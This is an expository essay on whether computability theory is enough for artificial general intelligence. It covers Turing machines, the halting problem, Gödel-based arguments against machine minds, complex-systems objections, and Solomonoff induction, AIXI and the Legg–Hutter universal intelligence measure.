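# Whether the theory of computation is enough for general intelligence, and how progress toward AGI is measured

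## What computability theory says, and three ways it could be enough

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It dates from 1936, when the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing, working independently, each gave an exact definition of such a procedure. Turing's definition was an imaginary machine. He also showed that one such machine can imitate any other when given a description of it. Almost every digital computer since then has followed that design.

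Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. If a digital computer can have such intelligence, it will have it by running some program, and a machine that can run any program can run that one. Whether the theory behind AGI has therefore been complete since 1936, with only engineering left to do, depends on what the theory is meant to be enough for and on exactly what the 1936 results establish.

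### Turing's machine

Church and Turing were both working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which the mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. Hilbert wanted a mechanical method for finding out whether any given formula of a standard system of logic is provable, and he expected that one existed. Proving that there is none requires first defining "mechanical method". The philosopher Jack Copeland explains in *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) that logicians call a method mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity from that person. In the 1930s, thousands of people did this sort of work for a living, under the job title "computer".

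Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, reduced the clerk's work to the operations of a simple machine. Instead of paper, the machine uses a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

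Turing's first example machine prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving an empty square after each for rough work. It starts on a blank tape in state 1 and needs only four rules.

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prints 0, moves right | 2 |
| 2 | moves right | 3 |
| 3 | prints 1, moves right | 4 |
| 4 | moves right | 1 |

After four moves the tape reads 0, blank, 1, blank, and the machine is back in state 1, where the cycle repeats. More interesting machines have longer tables, but with the same kinds of entries.

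Turing next turned the tables into strings of symbols. The first row above becomes DADDCRDAA, where DA stands for state 1, D for a blank square, DC for printing 0, R for a move to the right and DAA for state 2. He then replaced the letters with digits, which turns the four-rule machine into a single 47-digit whole number. The rest of the theory depends on this encoding, because it lets one machine have another machine's description on its tape.

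The universal machine works exactly this way. Its tape begins with a description of another machine. It keeps a record of that machine's situation (the contents of its tape, the scanned square and the current state). At each step it searches the description for the rule that fits, applies it, and records the new situation. The description is what we now call a program, and it is stored in the same memory as the data. The mathematician Barry Cooper (2012), in *Turing's Titanic Machine?*, regards this interchangeability of program and data as essential to what was new in Turing's model.

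Two consequences matter for AI. If an intelligent program exists, an ordinary computer with enough speed and memory can run it. And since programs are data, one program can write or alter another, as happens whenever a computer learns.

### What no program can do

A program can also receive its own text as input, and this leads to the best-known limit on computation. No general method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any given program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

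1. Suppose that there is a program, call it Checker, that takes the text of any program together with any input and always gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs for ever", after a finite time.
2. A program's text is data, so Checker can also examine what a program does when its input is its own text.
3. Use Checker to build a second program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary asks Checker what that program does on its own text. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
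4. Now run Contrary on the text of Contrary.
5. If it stops, then Checker must have answered "runs for ever", and Checker was wrong. If it runs for ever, then Checker must have answered "stops", and Checker was wrong again.
6. Checker was supposed never to be wrong. So Checker cannot exist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis first formulated this problem in the early 1950s, though people commonly credit it to Turing. Turing's version concerned machines meant to print figures forever, like the one in the table, and he proved that no machine can tell which of them will do so. He imagined a machine that tests every description number in turn and, for each machine that passes, copies out one figure of that machine's output. Eventually it reaches its own number, where the figure it must copy is the one it is about to write, so it never gets any further.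 Turing used this result to show that Hilbert's decision problem has no solution either.

The theorem rules out only a single program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it stops. People can still settle particular cases. For example, it is easy to see from the four rules above that the machine never stops.

### Two theses, and which of them bears on brains

Strictly, these theorems are about Turing machines. Extending them to "no method whatever" requires the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following fixed rules. The thesis is not a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an everyday notion, not a mathematical one. Turing wrote that all arguments for it are bound to be appeals to intuition.

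Turing's main argument is that a machine can copy each feature of the clerk's work. The clerk can tell only finitely many symbols apart and can take in only so much at a glance. Turing's example is two long rows of nines, one a digit longer than the other, which nobody can tell apart without counting. The clerk also needs only a finite number of states of mind, and can break any operation into steps that change a single symbol. Other definitions of computability provide indirect evidence. Church's looked nothing like Turing's, and several later ones look like neither, yet all of them pick out exactly the same functions. The logician Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, was convinced after he saw Turing's.

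The thesis concerns what a person can do by rote, and it is not obvious that a brain is following a list of instructions when it recognises a face or thinks up a proof. In an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Copeland criticises the "myth" that Turing showed his universal machine could simulate any machine at all, and cites several well-known philosophers of mind who repeat it. Turing proved that the universal machine can compute anything that any *Turing machine* can. Pigliucci (2013) made the same point against theories that treat the mind as a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, went further and argued that the thesis does not support such theories at all, and that they have to be judged as empirical hypotheses.

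The physical Church–Turing thesis does apply to brains. It is the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process, and the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of it in 1985. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues for it in three steps. First, as far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. Second, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. Third, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though the computing resources needed may grow exponentially. Brains are physical systems and have general intelligence, so if the thesis is true, some program does what a brain does.

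That is the best argument that an intelligent program exists, but every premise in it is a claim about physics and could turn out to be false. Logic alone does not guarantee the conclusion. Suppose a machine performs its first step in one second, its second in half a second, its third in a quarter, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it can solve the halting problem by running the program in question and checking whether it has stopped. The idea contains no contradiction, but nobody knows how to build such a machine.

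Experts differ on how seriously to take such doubts. Cooper treats the adequacy of Turing's model for nature as an open question, but he also quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who says there is no serious debate about the nature of computation, though outsiders might imagine one. Current research papers tend to follow Fortnow's view in practice. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025), for example, assumes the broad reading, including for the human brain. That seems reasonable, since no known physical device computes anything that a Turing machine cannot. Fox's argument is weakest in its phrase about exponential overhead, because a simulation that is possible in principle may still be useless.

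### Could a program be intelligent without anyone being able to tell?

Some researchers have drawn more alarming conclusions from undecidability. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied this result to superintelligence. They reasoned that some programs display superintelligence and others do not, so the property is undecidable, and we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

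Fox disputes the inference. First, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but allows a correct verdict on a particular one. This is clearly right, and it removes most of the inference's force, since people who want to know whether a machine is intelligent are usually asking about a particular machine.

Fox's other, more interesting objection is that Rice's theorem applies only to properties of *what* a program computes, not *how* it computes it. Some properties of the second kind are easy to decide, such as whether a machine has exactly ten states, which only takes counting. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on how a program computes. If ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each question, its replies would have been just as good, but we would hesitate to call it intelligent. If intelligence requires a certain speed, two programs with identical outputs can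 differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox offers this as a conjecture and concludes only that the question remains open.

I doubt that speed rescues very much, though, at least if intelligence means doing well on questions without limit.

No general method can decide which programs answer every question well and fast, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Suppose a program does answer every question well and fast. For any machine, we can alter the program so that, on a question *n* letters long, it first runs the machine for *n* steps and gives a nonsense answer if the machine has stopped by then. The altered program is still fast, and it answers every question well if and only if the machine never stops.

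However, anybody can decide whether a program passes a finite examination, meaning one that requires good enough answers to a fixed list of questions within a fixed time. They can run the program and mark its answers. How the program would do on other questions remains uncertain, as it does for human candidates.

### Turing's proposals of 1950

Turing himself proposed a finite test of behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (*Mind*, 1950). It replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot do so reliably.

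The end of the article deals with how to make such a machine. Turing suggested that programmers write something simpler than an adult mind, more like a child's, and then educate it, partly by reward and punishment. This depends on the interchangeability of program and data, because education has to change the machine's own rules of behaviour. Turing also expected a learning machine to make mistakes. In a 1947 lecture, which Cooper quotes, he had already said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The article doesn't give a general theory of how the child machine should learn, or an argument that its education would succeed in a reasonable time.

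### Existence, specification and feasibility

Whether the theory is enough depends on what we mean by general intelligence. Fox, following the statistician I. J. Good, calls a machine intelligent if it can match any person in many, and perhaps all, kinds of intellectual work. This is close to the definition of AGI given at the outset and will do for now, although other definitions differ on which tasks count and which people set the standard.

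The question of whether computability theory is enough for AGI breaks into three. The first is existence, or whether any program, however long or slow, meets the definition. The second is specification, or whether theory defines the program's required behavior precisely enough for someone to write it. The third is feasibility, or whether anyone can find the program and run it with the time, memory, data and money that people actually have.

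Chess shows how much the answers can differ. The rules end every game after a finite number of moves, so a program can label each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and work backwards. A position is winning if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is winning for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. This procedure yields perfect play once it reaches the opening position. So a perfect chess program provably exists, and its description fits on a page, but nobody can run it. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible lines of play, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^94 years. Remembering positions it had already examined would save an enormous amount of work, but the remaining work would still be far too much.

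For chess, then, existence and specification are settled, but perfect play is not feasible. Programs have nevertheless been able to beat every human player for decades. They search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest. So the fact that an ideal program can't be run doesn't prove that a program as good as a person is out of reach. General intelligence is harder than chess in one respect, because nobody has a set of rules from which to work backwards.

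The existence of a suitable program is also a much weaker condition than it sounds. Any function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a machine can hold all the answers in a table. There are only finitely many typed conversations of up to an hour, so some table contains a sensible reply at every point in all of them, and a Turing machine could look the replies up. This argument does not depend on the physical Church–Turing thesis. But the table would be larger than the universe, and nobody could fill it in without already knowing what a sensible reply is.

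Computability theory also limits how programs can be found, which is a separate problem from running them. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees examples of a function's inputs and outputs one at a time, and guesses a program for the function after each example. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and keeps it. Gold proved that no single learning algorithm succeeds for every function that a Turing machine can compute on all inputs, even though each of these functions has a correct program by definition.

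Papazov and Flammarion show that a learner can overcome this barrier with some information about running time. It can succeed for all functions that some program computes in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It can also succeed for Turing-computable functions in general if each example comes with a rough upper limit on the number of steps the computation took. The learner is guaranteed to stop making mistakes eventually, but there is no bound on when, and it may be unable to tell when it has made its last one.

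## Arguments that intelligence cannot be computed

If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, some program does what a human brain does. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to prove that no program could. The most famous attempts start from a theorem about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a machine can check every step of a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

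Gödel's example amounts to "this statement is unprovable in the system". The halting problem gives an example that is easier to picture. For any such system S, one can write a program called Searcher that goes through all the proofs in S one by one. Searcher stops only if it finds a proof that Searcher never stops.

1. Suppose S contains a proof that Searcher never stops. Then Searcher eventually finds it, and stops.
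2. Basic arithmetic is enough to trace a finite run of a program step by step. So S also contains a proof that Searcher stops.
3. S has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if S is consistent, it contains no proof that Searcher never stops. The search fails, and Searcher runs for ever.

"Searcher never stops" is then a true statement that S cannot prove, known as a Gödel sentence of S. This holds only if S is consistent. A system with slightly more arithmetic can carry out the four steps itself, and so prove that *if* it is consistent, Searcher never stops. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could combine the two results to prove the Gödel sentence, which is impossible if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

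### Lucas's argument

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem refutes the view of the mind as a machine.

1. A machine has finitely many types of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. Anyone can write these down as rules and axioms, so the arithmetical truths that the machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
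2. If that system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So a human mind can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms only produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding its Gödel sentences by a fixed rule has one that the rule never adds.

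Turing had replied to this kind of argument in 1950. He said that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that a person who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" over only that machine, since some other machine will answer correctly. Lucas answered that he was asking whether the mind is the same as a machine, not whether it is superior to one. He argued that if each proposed machine fails at something the mind can do, however trivial the failure, then none of them is the mind.

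That answer is logically fair, but it makes the argument much less relevant to AGI. Lucas accepts that engineers may one day build a machine to simulate any chosen piece of mental behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. A machine that matched people at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would satisfy almost any definition of AGI. Lucas even allows that a sufficiently complicated assembly of valves and relays might have a mind, though he would then no longer call it a machine.

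The argument also has a gap at premise 3. Following Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can often prove that conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to be a model of the person's own mind, the person has to know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent.

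The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, not settled policies. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, but people who discover that they have contradicted themselves withdraw something rather than assert everything. He concluded that people are fallible but self-correcting, and that a machine with both traits would still be subject to Gödel's results.

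That last step is wrong for at least one simple machine. The machine starts out believing that no program ever stops. It runs every program a little at a time and drops its belief about any program that does stop. It makes many mistakes but eventually corrects each one. It believes every sentence of the "Searcher never stops" type for a consistent system from the beginning, and never has reason to drop one. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the beliefs it ends up with, because no mechanical procedure can list them. The machine's only limitation is that it can never announce that a belief is final. Lucas admits that people are in much the same position, since we can never be completely certain that we won't have to rethink our arithmetic.

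Another objection is that the formal system that describes a human mind, if there is one, may be too complicated for any human to understand well enough to construct its Gödel sentence and see that it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* credits this objection to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help construct the sentence. But their help would not establish that the system is consistent.

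### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reformulated it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas had to judge whether somebody else's machine was consistent, but the new version only requires a mathematician to trust her own reasoning.

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of her mathematical reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So, on this supposition, F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
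3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But on the supposition, her reasoning is F′. So F′ both can and cannot establish the sentence.
6. The supposition is false, and it would be false of any other formal system too.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the problem is in step 2, because the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that one is a machine. If he is right, the contradiction in step 5 gives us no reason to reject step 1.

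Real mathematicians are also less reliable than step 2 requires. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and nobody found the error in it for eleven years. Penrose distinguishes such correctable slips from what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this distinction too vague, and it is hard to see how to make it precise. If "unassailable" describes how sure mathematicians feel, they have sometimes felt sure of false things. If it means that a statement will never need correcting, nobody can tell which beliefs qualify.

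LaForte, Hayes and Ford (1998), in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism*, argue that Penrose's case depends on switching between precise and imprecise senses of key terms such as "know". Mathematicians know that arithmetic is consistent in the everyday sense of having excellent grounds for believing it, and a program could have the same grounds. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows only that a consistent system cannot *prove* its own consistency.

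Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable mathematical problems of a certain type. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility. But nobody has ruled it out, and unless someone does, the theorems do not establish whether the mind is a machine.

### Hypercomputation

If Penrose were right, the brain would have to do something that no Turing machine can. Penrose looked for this ability in undiscovered physics at work in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because standard quantum computers compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, as Bringsjord (2009) points out in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*.

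Hypercomputation is the computing of functions that no Turing machine can compute. Many such functions exist, because programs are finite strings of symbols and can all be numbered, while the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers cannot. The mathematics of hypercomputers is well developed, and Bringsjord cites half a dozen works on it, but the proposals face problems in physics.

- **Infinitely precise networks.** A neural network whose connection strengths are real numbers could store the answers to every halting question in the endless digits of a single connection. Nobody can set or measure a physical quantity to infinitely many digits, and the slightest noise would wipe out all but the first few.
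- **Unusual spacetimes.** In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can run for ever while a person falling into a rotating black hole receives its result within a finite time. The computer would need unlimited energy and memory, and the person could not come back to report.
- **Trial-and-error machines.** These may change their answer any finite number of times, and only the last answer counts. The self-correcting machine described above is one, and a laptop with unlimited memory could run it. It counts as a hypercomputer only because we agree to ignore that nobody knows when the last answer has arrived.

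A supposed hypercomputer would also be hard to test, because for any finite list of its answers, some ordinary program gives the same ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said, "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far" (quoted by Walczak in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*).

Bringsjord thinks that people are the exception. His main evidence is that mathematicians define uncomputable functions and prove theorems about them. But reasoning about a function is different from computing it. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is a short piece of text, and a computer can check it without solving the halting problem. Bringsjord expects this reply, and says that AI researchers have yet to translate, without losing meaning, the richest formal languages used in such reasoning into terms a machine can use. He also appeals to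 Descartes, who predicted that no machine would ever use language as people do or act sensibly in all the events of life. The prediction about language seems much less plausible now than it did in 2009.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. They first set out this argument at length in a 2022 book. It does not rely on Gödel's theorems or on anything non-physical, and they describe themselves as strict materialists.

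Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. A person in a natural and social environment is one such system. They hold that complex systems are non-ergodic, so learning from past data cannot reproduce their behaviour.

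A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Formally, any region that the system's trajectories never leave must have probability zero or one. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each toss of a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6.

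The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who each began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, while the typical player has about 52 cents. About one in seven comes out ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

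They argue that machine learning faces the same kind of gap. Training adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where ℓ measures how far the model's output for *xᵢ* is from the correct answer *yᵢ*. A low average error is a reliable sign of good future results only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. It stops being reliable if people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that the past does not reveal.

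Anyone who uses a trained model on unfamiliar cases faces this danger, but the gamble is a poor illustration of it. The gamble's rules never change, a two-line program simulates it perfectly, and anyone who records the growth factor instead of the wealth will find a stable pattern. So a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack such recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on that further claim, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not prove.

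They also answer two standard arguments for AGI. The first is the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that training may never find the right network, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a fixed function. The second is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which they say is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain would require its equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure, and that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment.

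In their second reply, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. This is an important concession, because it means an intelligent program could still exist. They deny only that anyone could specify or find it. Their third reply misses the point, because a brain does not predict an open environment very well either, and a simulation that coped as well as the brain would be a general intelligence.

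### Rapaport's reply, and the case of human learning

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, has long held that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), he argues that no such proof has won general acceptance. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he applies this standard to Landgrebe and Smith's book. He argues that their word "cannot" could mean either that we know of no mathematical method that models complex systems or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, and give the halting problem as an example of this kind of impossibility, but offer evidence only for the first. They also appeal to the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. Rapaport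 replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus.

Rapaport also objects that a perfect model is unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith treat a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system as the only route to human-level intelligence. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. AGI requires only results within the human range, which is wide. Chess programs surpassed the world's best players without a model of any player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith themselves class steam engines and computers as complex systems, and engineers build both. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

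The harder problem for Landgrebe and Smith is that their argument seems to count against human intelligence too. A child also learns from a limited sample of the past and then has to act in a world that has changed, with no more of a statistical guarantee than a machine has. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If the brain is a physical system, then some physical mechanism handles novelty well enough without a guarantee, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. To show that AGI is impossible, they need a reason why no computer could run a mechanism that does equally well. The lack of a guarantee cannot be that reason, because brains lack one too.

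People who argue that intelligence cannot be computed could answer that evolution had billions of years and real organisms to work with, while engineers have recorded data. They say that much practical skill is unconscious and that suitable training data for it could never exist. This is their best point, but it concerns whether anyone can find the program, not whether one exists, and it would be much weaker if machines could gather experience by acting in the world.

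Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests because they cannot cope with sequences of symbols that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures and could not have been trained on proofs that did not yet exist. The weaker claim that machines cope with novelty less well than people do can still be tested.

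### A claimed proof that no algorithm is creative

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, claim to give the kind of formal proof that Rapaport asks for. They define AGI as the ability to be creative in some field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities" in that field. They then argue that an algorithm can only demonstrate the functional capabilities it had at the start, or combine and rearrange them. They conclude that no algorithm is truly creative and that AGI is therefore impossible.

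Mappouras told Mind Matters (2025) that he wanted precise definitions because discussions of creativity lacked them. One of his examples was an AI that could describe exactly where a clock's hands point at 6:30 but could not draw the clock. But that is a failure of one particular system, and the theorem is supposed to cover every possible system.

Whether the theorem is true depends on what it means for a capability to be "already present". If it means that the starting program and its inputs determine whatever the program will later do, the theorem is true but trivial, and it applies equally to any brain whose later behaviour follows from its earlier state and its experiences. If it means that the program can do the thing at the outset, or that somebody knows it will, the theorem is false. A program that begins with only the rules of chess plays badly at first, but it can become very strong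 by playing against itself, and its programmers may not know what openings it will discover.

Granting that algorithms can produce combinations weakens the argument further. A Turing machine's basic operations are printing, erasing, moving and changing state, and every possible program, including any intelligent one, is a combination of them. A new proof by a human mathematician is likewise an arrangement of familiar symbols and rules. A definition of creativity that excludes combinations therefore assumes the conclusion that algorithms are not creative. People would be exempt from the theorem only if they do something that is not computation, which is the point in dispute.

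Machines can be creative under a different definition. *Informal Concepts in Machines* (Ammon, 2010) describes a procedure that takes any mechanically generated list of computable functions and produces a computable function that is not on it, and it calls machines that go beyond any given list in this way creative. The standard method is to take the first function's value at 1, the second's at 2, and so on, and add one to each. The resulting function differs from every function on the list in at least one place, and a few lines of code can compute it. Mappouras and Rossides could object that the program already contained the method, but a mathematician who uses the same method also learned it from somewhere.

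## Mathematical definitions of an ideal general learner

No known argument rules out an intelligent program, but writing one requires a definition of what it should do. The rules of chess provide that definition for a chess program. The most ambitious attempt to provide one for general intelligence comes from algorithmic information theory, which grew out of computability theory in the 1960s and measures information by the length of programs. The theory uses Turing's universal machine to define a perfect predictor, and then a perfect decision-maker.

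### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine *U* print *x* and stop. If ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p*, then

K(*x*) = min { ℓ(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros. Its complexity is low despite its length, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. A typical series of coin flips has a complexity close to its own length, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

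The complexity of a string depends on the machine, just as a program can be short in one programming language and long in another. But any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator to the complexity, and that length is the same for every string.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff used program length to decide how much weight each possible explanation of some data deserves. Imagine feeding a universal machine with coin flips instead of a program. The chance of hitting on a particular program *p* is 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so each extra bit halves it. Solomonoff's prior, M(*x*), is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

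M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

After seeing *x*, the predictor assigns a probability of M(*x*1) / M(*x*) to the next digit being 1. In effect, it discards every program that has contradicted the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

Suppose that there are only three programs, and that the data begin 0, 1.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share at the start | Share after 0, 1 |
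|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 000000… | 78% | 0% |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010101… | 20% | 89% |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 010111… | 2% | 11% |

All three programs begin with 0, so the first digit doesn't change their relative weights. The predictor then assigns a probability of only 22% to the second digit being 1, because A has most of the weight. When the second digit is 1, it rules out A and leaves B with 8 times the weight of C. The next two digits, 0 and 1, fit both programs. The predictor then assigns a probability of 8/9 to the fifth digit being 0, but a 1 would rule out B and leave only C. Solomonoff's predictor does the same with every possible program.

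The predictor's guarantee is easy to prove for a sequence that some program of length K prints. The predictor always bets on the digit with more weight behind it, so each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), because the program that prints the sequence always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

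A similar result covers random sources. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of K(μ) ln 2 on the total expected squared error, where μ is the probability distribution that generates the data. If the shortest description of μ is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693 over all predictions, and the average over the first million is below 0.0007.

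*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this essentially solves the philosophical problem of justifying inferences from the past to the future. The guarantee assumes only that the data have some computable source.

### AIXI

A predictor does not have to choose anything. Hutter added choice in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where he introduced the agent now known as AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI chooses its action at step *t* by this rule:

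*aₜ* = arg max(*aₜ*) Σ(*eₜ*) max(*aₜ₊₁*) Σ(*eₜ₊₁*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*eₘ*) (*rₜ* + … + *rₘ*) · ξ

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over all programs *q* for which U(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *e₁*…*eₘ*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *aₜ*, *eₜ*, *rₜ* | the action at step *t*, the percept that follows it, and the reward in that percept |
| *m* | the last step of the agent's life |
| max(*a*) | pick the action *a* that makes everything to the right as large as possible; "arg max" returns the action itself |
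| Σ(*e*) | add up over every percept *e* that could come next |
| *q* | a program that might be the environment: it takes in actions and returns percepts |
| U, ℓ(*q*) | the universal machine, and the length of *q* in bits |
| ξ | the total weight of the environments that would return these percepts in reply to these actions |

AIXI keeps every environment program that fits its experience so far and weights each by 2^(−length). It works out the expected total reward of every possible plan, including plans whose later actions depend on later percepts, and takes the first action of the best one.

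Looking ahead matters even in very simple environments. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent earns a small reward for each step it rests at the bottom, nothing while it climbs, and a much larger reward when it slides down. An agent that maximises only its next reward never climbs, so it misses the larger reward.

AIXI is optimal only on average. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, other agents can beat it in particular environments, but no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights.

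### The universal intelligence measure

The same average provides a score for any agent. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in that environment, which is at most 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

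The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation scores higher.

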